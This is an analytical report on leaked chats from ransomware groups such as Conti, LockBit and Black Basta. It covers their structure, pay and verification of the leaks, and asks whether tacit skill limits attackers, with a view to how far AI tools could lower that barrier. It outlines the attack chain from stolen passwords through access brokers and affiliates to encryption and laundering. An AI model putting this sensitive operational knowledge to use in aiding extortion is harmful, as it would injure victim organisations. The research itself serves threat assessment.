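# What leaked ransomware group chats reveal about tacit skill as a barrier to cybercrime

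## How ransomware groups work and what tacit skill means

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so an attacker can demand payment for the key. Most groups that use it also steal data and threaten to publish it, and some now skip the encryption and rely on the threat alone. Early versions mostly locked single computers. In 2013 one gang combined strong encryption with cryptocurrency payment, which made the crime a workable business. From about 2018 attackers moved to whole company networks, where a stoppage does more damage and the ransom can be larger. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023), a study of Conti, then one of the largest groups, cites a count by the cryptocurrency-analysis firm Chainalysis of more than $600 million in ransom payments for 2021.

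Researchers have used internal chats leaked since 2022 from Conti and several other groups to study how the groups hired, trained and failed. The chats are also relevant to how many more people could carry out such attacks with AI systems that write code and operate tools on their own. That depends on what stops people today. If the obstacle is know-how that people can get only through practice or from others, an AI system has to supply it or do the work itself. AI would help much less with a lack of money or the lack of a partner who can be trusted with the ransom.

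### One attack, from entry to payout

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency (NCA) described the usual sequence of a ransomware attack in *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023). Suppose an employee of a mid-sized manufacturer works from a home computer, and malware on it copies their work password. The thief sells the password in bulk with others on an online marketplace, where most cost under $100. Nobody has singled out this manufacturer, because criminals mostly collect whatever access they can get and sort it afterwards.

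An access broker, who sells ready-made entry to other people's networks, does the sorting. The broker tests which passwords still work, discards those belonging to home users, estimates how many machines each company runs and looks up what it is worth. The broker then puts the manufacturer's login back on sale for thousands of dollars.

The buyer is an affiliate, an attacker who uses someone else's ransomware and keeps most of the ransom. The affiliate moves from the first machine to others on the network, gains wider permissions, copies files the manufacturer would not want published, and then starts the encryption. Much of the software used for this was made for system administrators or for the security testers companies hire to attack them. The manufacturer often notices nothing until the encryption starts.

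A core team, often salaried, builds the ransomware and runs the service. Its web portal gives each affiliate a fresh copy of the ransomware with its own encryption keys, a page for talking to the victim, and a "leak site" for publishing stolen files. This arrangement, called ransomware-as-a-service, keeps the core team at some distance from the break-in. When an affiliate attacked Royal Mail, the group LockBit at first denied involvement, and changed its account only after working out which affiliate was responsible.

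The affiliate usually handles the bargaining that follows, sometimes against a professional the victim has hired, and sets short deadlines to force a decision. Conti had a specialist for this. Gray and colleagues list a ransomware negotiator among five members the US State Department sought information about in 2022.

Victims pay less often than headlines suggest. If the manufacturer does pay, the core team and the affiliate split the cryptocurrency almost at once. Gray and colleagues found such a split at 17 of 32 known Conti payment addresses; the core team's share ranged from 5% to 40% and was most often 20%. A launderer, typically an outside service, breaks the money into smaller sums, moves it through several exchanges to make it harder to trace, and converts it into ordinary currency.

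The shares differ by source. The NCSC and NCA say the core team usually took about 45% until shortly before 2023, with the share falling as services competed for affiliates. They also describe Conti as mostly an in-house operation, which supplied the access, tools and procedures, paid most of its attackers a salary plus commission, and kept most of the profit. This is hard to reconcile with a 20% share. Perhaps Conti used both arrangements at the same time, since 15 of the 32 addresses showed no split, but the payment records alone are not enough to confirm this.

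At the cheap end of the market, a criminal can skip the service and buy ransomware code outright, or pick up a leaked copy. One seller listed the source code of a program called Dharma for $2,000. Such prices help explain why Tom Tugendhat, then Britain's security minister, wrote in the agencies' foreword that attackers no longer need "an advanced knowledge of computing". Yet the agencies also say that affiliates get the larger share of the ransom because they have more skill and do more of the work. Both statements can be true because renting ransomware only spares the affiliate from writing it, which the agencies call technically undemanding. The affiliate still has to do the harder work of operating inside an unfamiliar network. It is unclear how much of the affiliate's share is a reward for skill, because it also pays for hours, purchased access and the risk of arrest.

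### Tacit skill

Tacit skill is ability that people gain through practice or from other people and that written instructions do not fully convey. Codified knowledge, by contrast, can be set down in manuals, scripts or software.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used cycling to explain tacit skill in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, or even while holding a wrong theory of it. Instructions can take a pupil part of the way, but the pupil has to learn the rest by trying, and in doing so discovers "something we have not been able to tell him". Polanyi also argued that a medical student can learn every symptom from a textbook, but that this knowledge is useless until the student has practised at the bedside. He thought part of a skill could be made explicit, because studies of movement can identify some of the acts involved and trainers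 can use the results. But the learner must still find the knack of combining those acts.

Whether a better manual or a machine could supply a piece of tacit knowledge depends on why it stays unspoken. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge by the reason each is unspoken. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that somebody could write down but has not. The holder may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the learner lacks, as when a family recipe leaves out the fact that grandmother's oven runs hot. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and a person picks it up by living among its members. Riding a bicycle through traffic takes some of it, because the cyclist needs a feel for what other road users expect and will tolerate.

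In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his reply to reviewers of the book, Collins argued that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that nobody can yet foresee how to do the same for collective knowledge. He also warned against describing a craft as only one of the three, because they usually occur together and feel alike to the learner, who needs contact with somebody who already knows. Collins had seen this in his first study, of scientists in the early 1970s who were learning to build a new kind of laser. Much of what they had to learn from one another was merely relational.

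Bodily skill hardly matters for a ransomware affiliate, but relational gaps do. These are things a manual's writer forgets to mention because every colleague knows them. The affiliate also needs collective knowledge to bargain and to guess how a company's staff will react to something odd on their screens. An AI system should be best at filling relational gaps, because it has learned from a great deal of writing and can answer questions at any hour.

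*A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980), a report funded by the US Air Force, describes how people acquire tacit skill as they progress from novice to expert. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004) illustrates the stages with a learner driver. A novice follows rules that ignore the situation, such as changing to second gear when the speedometer reaches 10, and stalls on a hill. An advanced beginner has heard enough engines to change gear by the sound. A competent driver notices so much that she has to choose what to attend to, without a rule for choosing correctly, and she feels responsible for her mistakes. A proficient driver senses at once that she is taking a wet bend too fast, but has to think about what to do. An expert takes her foot off the accelerator without having to think.

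Dreyfus supports the scheme mainly by description. He reports only one experiment of his own, in which the international chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This result comes from a single expert, so it is little evidence for the stages between novice and expert. The stages are still a useful vocabulary for describing skill. Dreyfus thinks that people who seek the safety of rules do not get beyond competence. If he is right, a crew that works from a manual should do tolerably on networks that resemble the manual's examples and badly on others.

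### Weapons programmes, and where the analogy fails

Researchers on weapons proliferation began studying tacit knowledge because the history did not fit the usual view that a state or terrorist group needs only materials, equipment and a recipe. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) suggested that if designers stopped passing on their tacit knowledge, nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, become uninvented. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

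Learning took longer in bioweapons work. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, describes her interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. In the 1970s the Soviet Union staffed a new facility with leading virologists, who needed about five years to learn weapons work even with experienced people from another site to train them. The Americans, who had no predecessors to learn from, estimated that they took about two decades to feel they knew enough. One Russian veteran told her that a terrorist group could easily make a biological weapon. She asked him to go through the process stage by stage. At each stage he added something the group would have to know, and by the end he had changed his mind.

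*Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan, likewise concludes that money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure are not enough to produce a weapon. But these histories do not isolate the effect of tacit skill. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) attributes much of the difficulty to management, the organisation of work, and secrecy, which stops knowledge from spreading inside a covert programme. Criminals also work in secret. Another study of the Kazakh case, *Bioweapons proliferation*, argues that existing accounts of tacit knowledge are too weak a basis for assessing threats. Specialists also disagree about how technology affects the barrier. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has already partly lowered it, while *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative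 in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that assessments of AI overrate explicit knowledge and underrate tacit knowledge.

Computing differs from both kinds of weapon in ways that should make tacit skill matter less. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of explicit knowledge as whatever people can store, copy and transfer impersonally, such as computer files. A person has to carry out a laboratory protocol by hand, but a computer carries out a program, so an unskilled buyer can get the results of a programmer's skill without acquiring it. Such programs can also spread quickly. According to the NCSC and NCA, code that exploits certain critical flaws is in most cases widely available on criminal forums less than a week after the software maker releases a fix.

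Hacking also gives faster feedback than bioweapons work. In her later book, *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that specialised knowledge matters so much in that work because living organisms are sensitive to handling and surroundings, and so behave unpredictably. A laboratory worker may find out late that something has gone wrong, and may never find out why. A command on a computer usually works or returns an error within seconds, and a learner can set up a practice network cheaply and break it as often as necessary.

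The contrast is smaller inside a victim's network. Companies set up their systems differently, so a practice copy never exactly matches the real network. The most important feedback is whether a defender has noticed the intruder, and the intruder may not find out until the defender removes them. If tacit skill is still a barrier in ransomware work, it should be one here and in ransom negotiations, where copied software helps least.

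### Telling skill from the other barriers

A barrier is anything that keeps a would-be offender from completing an attack. Lack of skill is one; the others are lack of labour, access, money and trusted partners. (Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws a similar line between what attackers know and what they have in organisation, infrastructure, funds and time.)

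Labour is the time people spend working. Gray and colleagues found that Conti's work centred on routine infrastructure maintenance, and that the best-connected people in the chats were managers, who followed up on tasks and handled wages. Access can be bought, as the manufacturer's password showed.

Conti also shows that a shortage of money can stop a group that still has its people and tools. In early 2022 the person in charge, whom the NCA connected with a cryptocurrency wallet holding about $95 million, appears to have left with most of the funds. The attackers were presumably as skilled as before, but the wider group received a message to disband for the time being because there was no money to pay them.

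Trust is harder to see. Nurse and Bada (2019) note in *The Group Element of Cybercrime* that members of an online crime group may know one another only online. Each therefore has to judge strangers by reputation, and a newcomer has none. The NCSC and NCA say that the small groups who buy cheap ransomware code tend to have lower skills and often also lack the connections to join more profitable arrangements. Their modest ransoms alone therefore don't show whether they are held back by low skill or by a lack of connections.

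Attackers can also use one resource to make up for lacking another. Money can buy access from a broker, and it can hire skill if the hired expert is honest. A beginner working alone may therefore get stuck at a point where, in a group, they would ask a colleague to take over.

To show that tacit skill held people back, we need evidence that they failed despite having the instructions and tools, and that they got better through practice or coaching. An attacker with a good manual might also fail because they ran out of time, bought a login that had stopped working, or followed a page that was wrong. A group's results might improve because its targets got easier or its worst performers left. Seeing both failure and improvement in the same people, on similar work, rules out most of these explanations.

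How a group solves a problem also helps show what it lacked. If adding people solves it, the group was short of labour. If adding a paragraph to the manual solves it, the missing knowledge was at most relational, and it is now codified. If the manual is complete and a newcomer still needs weeks beside somebody experienced, the missing skill is tacit in the stronger sense.

LockBit made a mistake in its negotiation with Royal Mail that probably came from not knowing the law rather than from a lack of tacit skill. The attacker argued that the company should pay because a leak could bring a fine under data-protection law, but failed to grasp that the attack was already public, so the regulator might fine the company whether it paid or not. A more experienced negotiator might have avoided this mistake, but data-protection law is written down, and an hour's reading could have corrected it.

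## The leaked records and what they can show

Researchers need records of daily work over months to see the same attackers fail and then improve. Ransomware groups do not publish such records, but since 2022 insiders and hackers have leaked them from five groups. Four of the archives consist mostly of messages between members. The fifth, from LockBit, is the database behind the web portal its affiliates use, and its chats are negotiations with victims.

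### Five archives

Conti's messages leaked because of the war in Ukraine. The group declared its support for the Russian government after the invasion of February 2022, and on 27 February a Twitter account began posting links to the group's internal files. Gray and colleagues attribute the leak to a Ukrainian security researcher, while Cornell, Roughan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network*, attribute it to an apparent insider.

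The files included source code and chat logs from two messaging systems, Jabber and Rocket.Chat. Most research uses the Jabber logs, but studies report different sizes for them. Gray and colleagues found 168,624 messages and 463 accounts, and Cornell and colleagues found 168,740 messages and 450 accounts. Ruellan, Paquet-Clouston and Garcia (2023), in *Conti Inc*, worked with 168,711 messages but only 346 accounts, perhaps because they counted only accounts that had sent something. The account totals are not counts of people, since one person could use several accounts.

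An anonymous leaker uploaded Black Basta's chats on 11 February 2025, but they attracted little notice until a security firm wrote about them nine days later. In a note, the leaker complained that the group had hacked Russian banks, according to SecurityWeek's *Black Basta Leak Offers Glimpse Into Group’s Inner Workings*. The leak contains more than 196,000 messages, according to the security company Vectra AI; SecurityWeek rounds the number to 200,000. The messages come from Matrix, another chat platform, according to *Leaked Black Basta chat logs reveal the gang’s operations* (Paganini, 2025).

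A hacker who claimed to be from Prague stole LockBit's database in early May 2025. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) describes 14 tables in it, covering user accounts, copies of the ransomware, payment addresses and 208 negotiation chats. In many of the chats, the victim never wrote anything. The researchers analysed only the attackers' messages in 51 of the 208 chats.

The leak from The Gentlemen, a group that appeared in mid-2025, began with a break-in at its hosting company. The group's administrator acknowledged the loss on 4 May 2026. The next day a seller asked $10,000 for the data, then released part of it free on 8 May. According to Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026), the release contains 3,366 messages from 22 chat rooms and nine accounts. KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026) dates the messages from 7 November 2025 to 30 April 2026.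 The seller may hold much more. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) describes a partial copy of about 44 megabytes and a screenshot from the seller showing some 16 gigabytes, though much of the 16 gigabytes could be files other than chats.

The Silent Ransom Group, also called Luna Moth, relies mostly on stolen data rather than encryption. Ladner (2026), in *Ransomware-Gruppe Luna Moth betreibt Datenerpressung wie ein Geschäftsmodell*, dates the leak to 5 October 2026. The leaker is unknown and gave no motive. Martin (2026), in *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms*, reports "thousands of messages". An Italian forum user, nuke, gives an exact count of 5,692 in *Luna Moth Files*, but this figure is unconfirmed.

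| Archive | Made public | Size | Period covered | Main gaps | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conti | February 2022 | About 168,700 Jabber messages; 88,110 more on Rocket.Chat | June 2020 to March 2022 | 16 November 2020 to 29 January 2021; a later server | Cornell and colleagues; Gray and colleagues |
| Black Basta | February 2025 | About 196,000 messages | 18 September 2023 to 28 September 2024 | The group's last months | SecurityWeek; Vectra AI |
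| LockBit panel | May 2025 | 208 negotiation chats; 75 user accounts | 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025 | Conversations among members | Castaño and colleagues |
| The Gentlemen | May 2026 | 3,366 messages in 22 rooms | 7 November 2025 to 30 April 2026 | Rooms for tools, reference material and choosing targets; the newcomers' server | Ransom-ISAC; KELA |
| Silent Ransom Group | October 2026 | Thousands of messages; 5,692 by one unconfirmed count | August 2025 to September 2026 | Phone calls | Martin; nuke |

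### Checking that a leak is genuine

Chat logs can be faked, so researchers check them against evidence a forger could not have arranged. Payments are the best such evidence, because Bitcoin keeps a public, permanent record of every transaction. Gray and colleagues found that addresses mentioned in the Conti chats had received money from addresses already linked to Conti and to Ryuk, an earlier ransomware program run by the same people. They also report that gaps in the logs coincide with times when police disrupted the group.

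The Silent Ransom Group archive has partly passed a similar check. Martin reports that Chainalysis tied addresses in it to known extortions by the group but would not vouch for everything in the archive. Martin also notes that the FBI had already warned of the group's most unusual tactic, sending impostors into victims' offices, but this is weaker support because a forger could have read the warning. Four days after the release, Check Point still wrote "if authentic" (quoted in Palmer, *Luna Moth Leaks Shed Light on Ransomware Group's Inner Workings*, 2026). By the end of the month, Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond to extortion, treated the leak as genuine in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

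The administrator of The Gentlemen confirmed that somebody had broken into part of the chat server and that a leaked password was real. He had reason to play down the damage, and he claimed that the more important systems were safe, but he had no obvious reason to admit to a break-in that had not happened. Check Point Research also found eight different contact addresses for attackers in samples of the group's ransomware from 29 attacks, which it considers consistent with the nine accounts in the chats. This is weak evidence, because both numbers are small and Check Point Research expects that the group has more affiliates than these.

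A leak can pass all these checks and still be incomplete, because the leaker may have deleted messages before releasing it. Ruellan and colleagues suggest that whoever released the Conti logs may have removed the missing ten weeks to avoid incriminating themselves. The other proposed explanation for the gap is police disruption. In either case, researchers cannot see what a recruit who joined in the autumn of 2020 did for much of their first winter.

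### What members talked about

The 168,000 messages, many only a word or two long, were too many to read quickly, so Ruellan and colleagues used topic modelling, which sorts text by the words that tend to occur together. Their version, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. The program calculates both from word counts, and a person must then read the lists and decide what each topic is about.

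The study treated everything one account had written as a single document. The researchers first removed duplicate messages, because the log stores a group message once for each recipient. They then removed punctuation and common words and reduced the rest to dictionary forms. Excluding accounts with fewer than 100 words left cut the sample from 346 accounts to 137. They tried different numbers of topics and chose five, which gave the most coherent word lists and little overlap.

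They named the five topics business; technical; internal tasking and management; malware; and customer service and problem-solving. On average, 44% of an account's text fell under business or management and 32% under the technical and malware topics. Only six of the 137 accounts devoted more than 95% of their text to one topic. The researchers call the other 131 all-rounders, and conclude that a large ransomware service needs a workforce with more than technical skills. They checked their results against the roles that security analysts had assigned by reading the chats, and the two mostly agreed. For example, the text from the two accounts that analysts had identified as the bosses' was almost entirely about business.

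The study shows that running Conti took a lot of administration. It is much weaker evidence that the members were versatile, because people can discuss work they can't do. For example, a programmer who writes mostly about code but often asks when he will get his salary counts as an all-rounder. Ruellan and colleagues warn that newcomers may have talked more about personnel matters because they were new, and that they did not account for when each message was sent.

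Topic modelling is also poorly suited to studying how people learned, because it ignores word order and context and so can barely distinguish somebody asking for help from somebody giving it. Much of the coaching in the logs probably falls under problem-solving, which the model put in the same topic as orders and payments. To find out who taught whom, a researcher has to read the conversations in order.

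### Who is easy to see and who is not

Cornell and colleagues studied when Conti's accounts wrote to one another and ignored most of what they wrote. Their baseline is a simple model in which each account writes to each of its contacts at random moments but at a constant average rate, λ = W/T, where W is the number of messages from the account to that contact and T is the time for which records exist. The real messages did not fit, partly because people in a conversation send several in a row. The researchers therefore counted a message as part of the same episode if the account had written to the same contact within the previous hour. This brought the timing closer to the model, and longer cut-offs improved the fit very little.

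They then divided the record into 14-day windows and compared the traffic between each pair of accounts across windows. The windows fell into four longer periods. Two windows from the same period had an average correlation of 0.43 (1 would mean that the same accounts wrote to each other in the same proportions), compared with 0.09 for two windows from different periods. Conti's pattern of contacts in the summer of 2020 had little in common with its pattern a year later, so an organisation chart drawn from all twenty months combines several different structures.

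Cornell and colleagues started at many different points in each period, read forward, and counted how many new accounts appeared. The most important result for studying skill is that the busiest quarter of accounts appeared early wherever they started, while the rest kept appearing throughout. People who seldom write would produce some of this pattern, so the researchers also shuffled the episodes within each period, which kept every account as active as before but removed the original order. New accounts soon became rare in the shuffled version but kept arriving in the real order, often in bursts. Many of the quieter accounts were active only briefly.

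The typical account in the Conti logs wrote to only two others. Recruits who left within weeks because they could not do the work are likely to be among these quiet accounts, though they may not be the majority. Other quiet accounts probably belonged to customers, experienced attackers who talked elsewhere, or senior members using a second name, and some may have belonged to affiliates who contacted the core team only when an attack was ready. A researcher who looks at only a few months of messages will miss many of the recruits who failed early.

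Researchers' choices add to the imbalance. Gray and colleagues read all the Jabber messages but concentrated on the 50 best-connected of 463 accounts when working out who did what. Ruellan and colleagues set a 100-word minimum, which removed 209 accounts, three-fifths of their total. Both choices make sense for a study of how Conti functioned, but they leave out many of the people who would matter in a study of who could not do the work.

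A change of servers also makes departures hard to count. On 22 October 2021, a Conti member sent out 139 copies of instructions for moving to a new server, all within four minutes. The leak does not include that server. Many people went quiet on the old one afterwards, though some of the busiest members kept using it for a long time. Someone who disappears from the logs that autumn may have quit or may have moved to the new server.

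### What never reached the archives

All five groups had lasted long enough to produce records worth leaking. A person who bought a stolen password, failed to get any further and lost interest left no chat log. The archives can therefore show what slowed people inside a working group, but they are poor evidence about what stops outsiders from starting. Ruellan and colleagues add that Conti was one of the biggest services and may not be typical even of ransomware groups.

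The groups also overlap. SecurityWeek reports that many researchers believe Conti in effect re-formed as Black Basta, and Ransom-ISAC judges with moderate to high confidence that The Gentlemen are a successor to Black Basta. If the same training method or mistake appears in all three archives, it could come from one circle of people who kept their habits from group to group, so it shouldn't count as three independent findings.

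The Gentlemen export has gaps where a study of learning most needs evidence. Ransom-ISAC found references in the chats to rooms for tools, phishing, choosing targets and a knowledge base, none of which are among the 22 exported rooms. Check Point Research, however, describes the leaked conversations as coming from several of these same rooms. Ransom-ISAC's account seems more reliable because it lists the exported rooms and counts the references to missing ones, unless the two teams had different copies. If Ransom-ISAC is right, nobody outside can say how good the group's written instructions were, so it is hard to tell whether a member who asked for help lacked practice or adequate instructions.

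Newcomers are mostly missing from this archive too. In January 2026 the administrator mentioned an older chat server that was still running and had newcomers on it, but the leak doesn't include that server. Most accounts in the archive belong to people the group already trusted, and the administrator wrote about half of the messages. Ransom-ISAC could confirm 66 victims from the chats, about 16% of those the group is known to have claimed.

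LockBit's database labels 62 of its 75 users "newbie", but the label may only mean that a user was new to LockBit. Castaño and colleagues found that at least seven users had names similar to those of affiliates on the group's earlier platform, so some users were probably not new to the work. The database also records when users logged in and what attackers wrote to victims, but not any questions beginners asked colleagues about how to get into a network.

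Speech is the largest gap in the records. The Silent Ransom Group gets into companies by telephone. One person poses as IT support and keeps the victim calm while a partner operates the computer remotely, and the two coordinate by text. Palmer reports that the callers had scripts covering common reactions, including distrust. The archive preserves these scripts, which are codified knowledge, but not how a caller sounded or what an experienced caller told a new one after a bad call. According to analysts cited by Ruellan and colleagues, Conti had physical offices, where a beginner could ask someone at the next desk for help.

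Researchers will also miss some written help. Of The Gentlemen's 3,366 messages, 273 consist only of an image, so a text search will not find a screenshot of a failed attempt. Late in 2021, some Conti members exchanged encrypted messages that researchers cannot read. These gaps probably make coaching look rarer than it was, so finding no requests for help in the logs is only weak evidence that nobody needed it.

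### Boasts, jokes and slang

The messages members did write are not always true. The Silent Ransom Group chats mix real negotiations with fantasies, such as a plan to make masks modelled on particular lawyers. Martin found no evidence that anyone carried out the plan. In its own records, the group claims roughly $200 million in settlements, a figure nobody has verified. A group that exaggerates its income may also exaggerate its abilities. Complaints and reports of failure should be more reliable, since members gain little by inventing them, although an attacker might blame a tool for his own mistake.

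Tone can also make the chats hard to interpret. After Black Basta attacked the American hospital company Ascension in 2024, members discussed whether to hand over the decryption key for free. SecurityWeek notes that it is not always easy to tell their sincere remarks from sarcastic ones.

Analysts also reach different conclusions depending on which events they examine. The security firm KELA traced a two-day Black Basta break-in at a Brazilian company and described a structured operation. Another firm, Prodaft, described the gang as mostly inactive because of internal conflicts. They could both be right, since KELA's example is a successful attack from October 2023, while Prodaft was describing early 2025, after the leaked messages end.

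Most of the messages are in Russian, and criminals use slang partly to keep outsiders from understanding. Ruellan and colleagues relied on machine translation and warn that it may have lost some of the meaning. Gray and colleagues had the help of a native Russian speaker who knew the criminal underground, and they kept a dictionary of slang. Such knowledge helps with passages like Conti's instructions for moving to a new server, which say in English translation that "the toad" will stop working unless members change their settings. Russian speakers call Jabber "zhaba", which means toad, because the two words sound alike. Cornell and colleagues print the word in capitals, as though it were the server's name. This mistake doesn't affect a study of who wrote to whom, but a similar one in a study of skill could make a routine remark look like incompetence or hide real incompetence.

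### Using stolen data

Researchers who use these archives are working with stolen private messages without the consent of the people in them. Gray and colleagues considered the ethics of this using the Menlo Report, a guide to ethics in computing research published by the US Department of Homeland Security in 2012. They argue that the chats were already widely available, that the members used pseudonyms, and that the benefit to society outweighs a small additional risk. They did not try to identify anybody and left out real names even where these were public.

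University ethics committees have also allowed such work. The University of Montreal's committee approved Ruellan and colleagues' study as minimal risk and did not require consent. A Deakin University committee that handles projects of higher than low risk approved Cornell and colleagues' study of much the same messages, accepting that asking members of Conti for consent would be impractical. Ruellan and colleagues replaced the members' aliases with numbers, while Cornell and colleagues print one member's alias.

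The argument that the data are already public is stronger for the offenders than for other people in the records. Gray and colleagues found that some of Conti's employees did not know they were working for criminals. Martin describes a list of Silent Ransom Group recruits that includes a 17-year-old, and says it is unclear whether all the recruits understood what the work was for. Coveware reports that the leak identified several of the group's victims who had paid specifically to keep their cases private. Repeating victims' names in further publications makes the exposure worse, and a study of skill does not require them, only a record of who attempted what, in which order, and whether it worked.

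## How the work was divided and which skills were scarce

Conti is the best group to start with because it was large enough to give most jobs to separate people. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) puts its size at from 65 to more than 100 employees. In a smaller group, one person may write code, break into networks and negotiate with victims, so it is hard to tell which of these skills the group would have struggled to replace.

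### The jobs at Conti

Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022) divides Conti's members into eight main groups. Coders wrote the ransomware and the web panels and servers that supported it. System administrators set up and maintained machines and helped colleagues with IT problems. Reverse engineers took other people's programs apart to find out how they worked. In mid-2020, while Conti was building its own ransomware, they studied a rival program called Maze. "Crypters" rewrote the group's software so that antivirus products would not recognise it, and testers checked whether this worked. A human resources team found candidates and arranged interviews.

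Most of these jobs took the kind of training that ordinary employers also pay for. Conti could split a program into modules and give one to a programmer who did not know what the whole program was for. The man who probably built the server side of Trickbot, malware that Conti used to get into networks, did not know what his software did, and a colleague told him it was for analysing advertising. If someone can do a job without knowing it is criminal, the job can't require much know-how that only criminals have.

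Crypting is closer to a criminal craft, but crypters worked closely with testers. Each attempt either passed or failed, so crypters could learn by trial and error without alerting a victim.

The remaining two groups worked on current victims. The offensive team did the work inside the victim's network that affiliates do in other ransomware operations. The negotiation staff worked out what the victim could afford, made the demand, and then coaxed or threatened the victim. They also ran the leak site.

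### Following the wages

Gray and colleagues studied the division of labour by looking at payments. They searched the chats for Bitcoin addresses and found 666, all but one of them in the Jabber logs. They read the ten messages before and the ten after each address to label it as a salary, a reimbursement, a ransom payment or something else. Three of the researchers split the labelling, with one person assigned to each address.

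To check that they were labelling consistently, three raters separately labelled the same 100 randomly chosen posts. Gray and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is how often pairs of raters agreed, and Pₑ is how often they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The raters scored 0.73, which is good enough for totals by category, though some individual addresses probably have the wrong label.

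Salaries were Conti's main expense, at least among the costs that show up in the chats. Salary addresses received $21.9 million, about 70% of the $31.2 million in expenses that the researchers identified. Another $5.4 million went to addresses that members used for both salaries and reimbursements.

Gray and colleagues worked out the roles of the 50 best-connected accounts. The top five all belonged to managers, who controlled payments, operations, programmers and the building of malware. This is limited evidence about skill, partly because the kappa test covered only the payment labels, not the roles. Managers also sent bulk messages, such as reminders to supply a payment address, which can make anyone with a full contact list well connected in minutes. One of the top five sent 148 of the 168 copies of the server-move instructions that Cornell and colleagues found. The ranking shows who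 coordinated the work, but the group might have replaced a coordinator more easily than an attacker.

### What one manager's budget shows about pay

One of these managers, who oversaw development and infrastructure, sent the group's leader a breakdown of his monthly wage bill. Gray and colleagues reproduce it, and dividing each amount by the number of people gives the average pay.

| Team | Monthly budget | People | Average per person |
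|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | $97,447 | 52 | $1,874 |
| New team | $4,000 | 3 | $1,333 |
| Reverse engineering | $23,347 | 16 | $1,459 |
| Research | $12,500 | 6 | $2,083 |
| Intelligence | $9,000 | 4 | $2,250 |
| Total | $146,294 | 81 | $1,806 |

One member of the new team had not started yet, so the other two may have been earning $2,000 each. Among the established teams, the reverse engineers earned the least, 22% below the main team's average, although reverse engineering is one of the more specialised jobs in computing. The intelligence staff, who research companies, earned the most. This order suggests that pay did not track technical difficulty.

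Gray and colleagues traced far larger sums to leading figures. About $1.2 million went to addresses that an operations manager appeared to claim as his own, $470,000 to the manager who wrote the budget, and $400,000 to a developer. A member of the main team on average pay would have earned about $37,500 over the twenty months of the chats. The operations manager's total is 32 times that, and the developer's is nearly 11 times.

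Some of this money may have been other people's wages. Check Point Research says that the manager who wrote the budget paid part of the workforce himself, and $470,000 would have covered his teams for little more than three months. Gray and colleagues also found two sets of four accounts that seem to have shared wallets, and they call their figures for individuals incomplete.

Pay should not be treated as a measure of scarcity for other reasons too. The pay a programmer will accept depends on what local employers offer. When Conti advertised $2,000 a month on criminal forums in July 2021, people there complained that it was recruiting "galley slaves", according to Patrick's *Conti leaks*. The averages also conceal wide differences, since the manager who wrote the budget told the leader that some coders made $5,000 to $10,000. Patrick also writes that new employees typically earned $10,000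 to $20,000 a month, five to eleven times the average in the budget, but the budget is better evidence because the manager had to pay the wages it listed.

People who thought they had a legitimate job had no reason to ask for extra pay to cover the risk of prison. When a programmer worked out what he was building, Conti offered him a raise, which was for his continued cooperation rather than any added skill. Conti also fined coders for poor performance and gave its employee of the month a bonus of half a salary, so actual pay could be above or below the budgeted amount.

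The budget's largest gap is that it covers only one manager's area and leaves out most of the attackers, whose skill matters most here. Negotiation staff earned a commission of 0.5% to 1% of the ransom. On a $2 million payment, that is $10,000 to $20,000, or roughly five to eleven months of the main team's average wage. But the amount depends as much on the victim's wealth as on the negotiator.

The budget shows that ordinary technical labour was cheap for Conti. This payroll would have cost about $1.8 million a year. Gray and colleagues identified $77.9 million in confirmed and likely ransom payments to Conti, although affiliates took a large part of it. With that income, Conti could afford another sixteen reverse engineers if it could find them.

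### Managers and the cost of size

Four research teams have used the Conti messages to map who worked with whom. They all relied on the same leak, so any agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

*Inside the leak* (Paternoster, Nazzari and colleagues, 2025) compared each member's position in the network with the role that the content of the messages suggested. It found a hierarchy with defined leaders and specialised tasks, much as in a legal business. According to *Inside ransomware groups* (Phipps and Nurse, 2026), the study also found that Conti's senior managers dealt closely with ordinary members, whereas earlier research had found that leaders of traditional criminal groups kept their distance. Working online may explain the difference.

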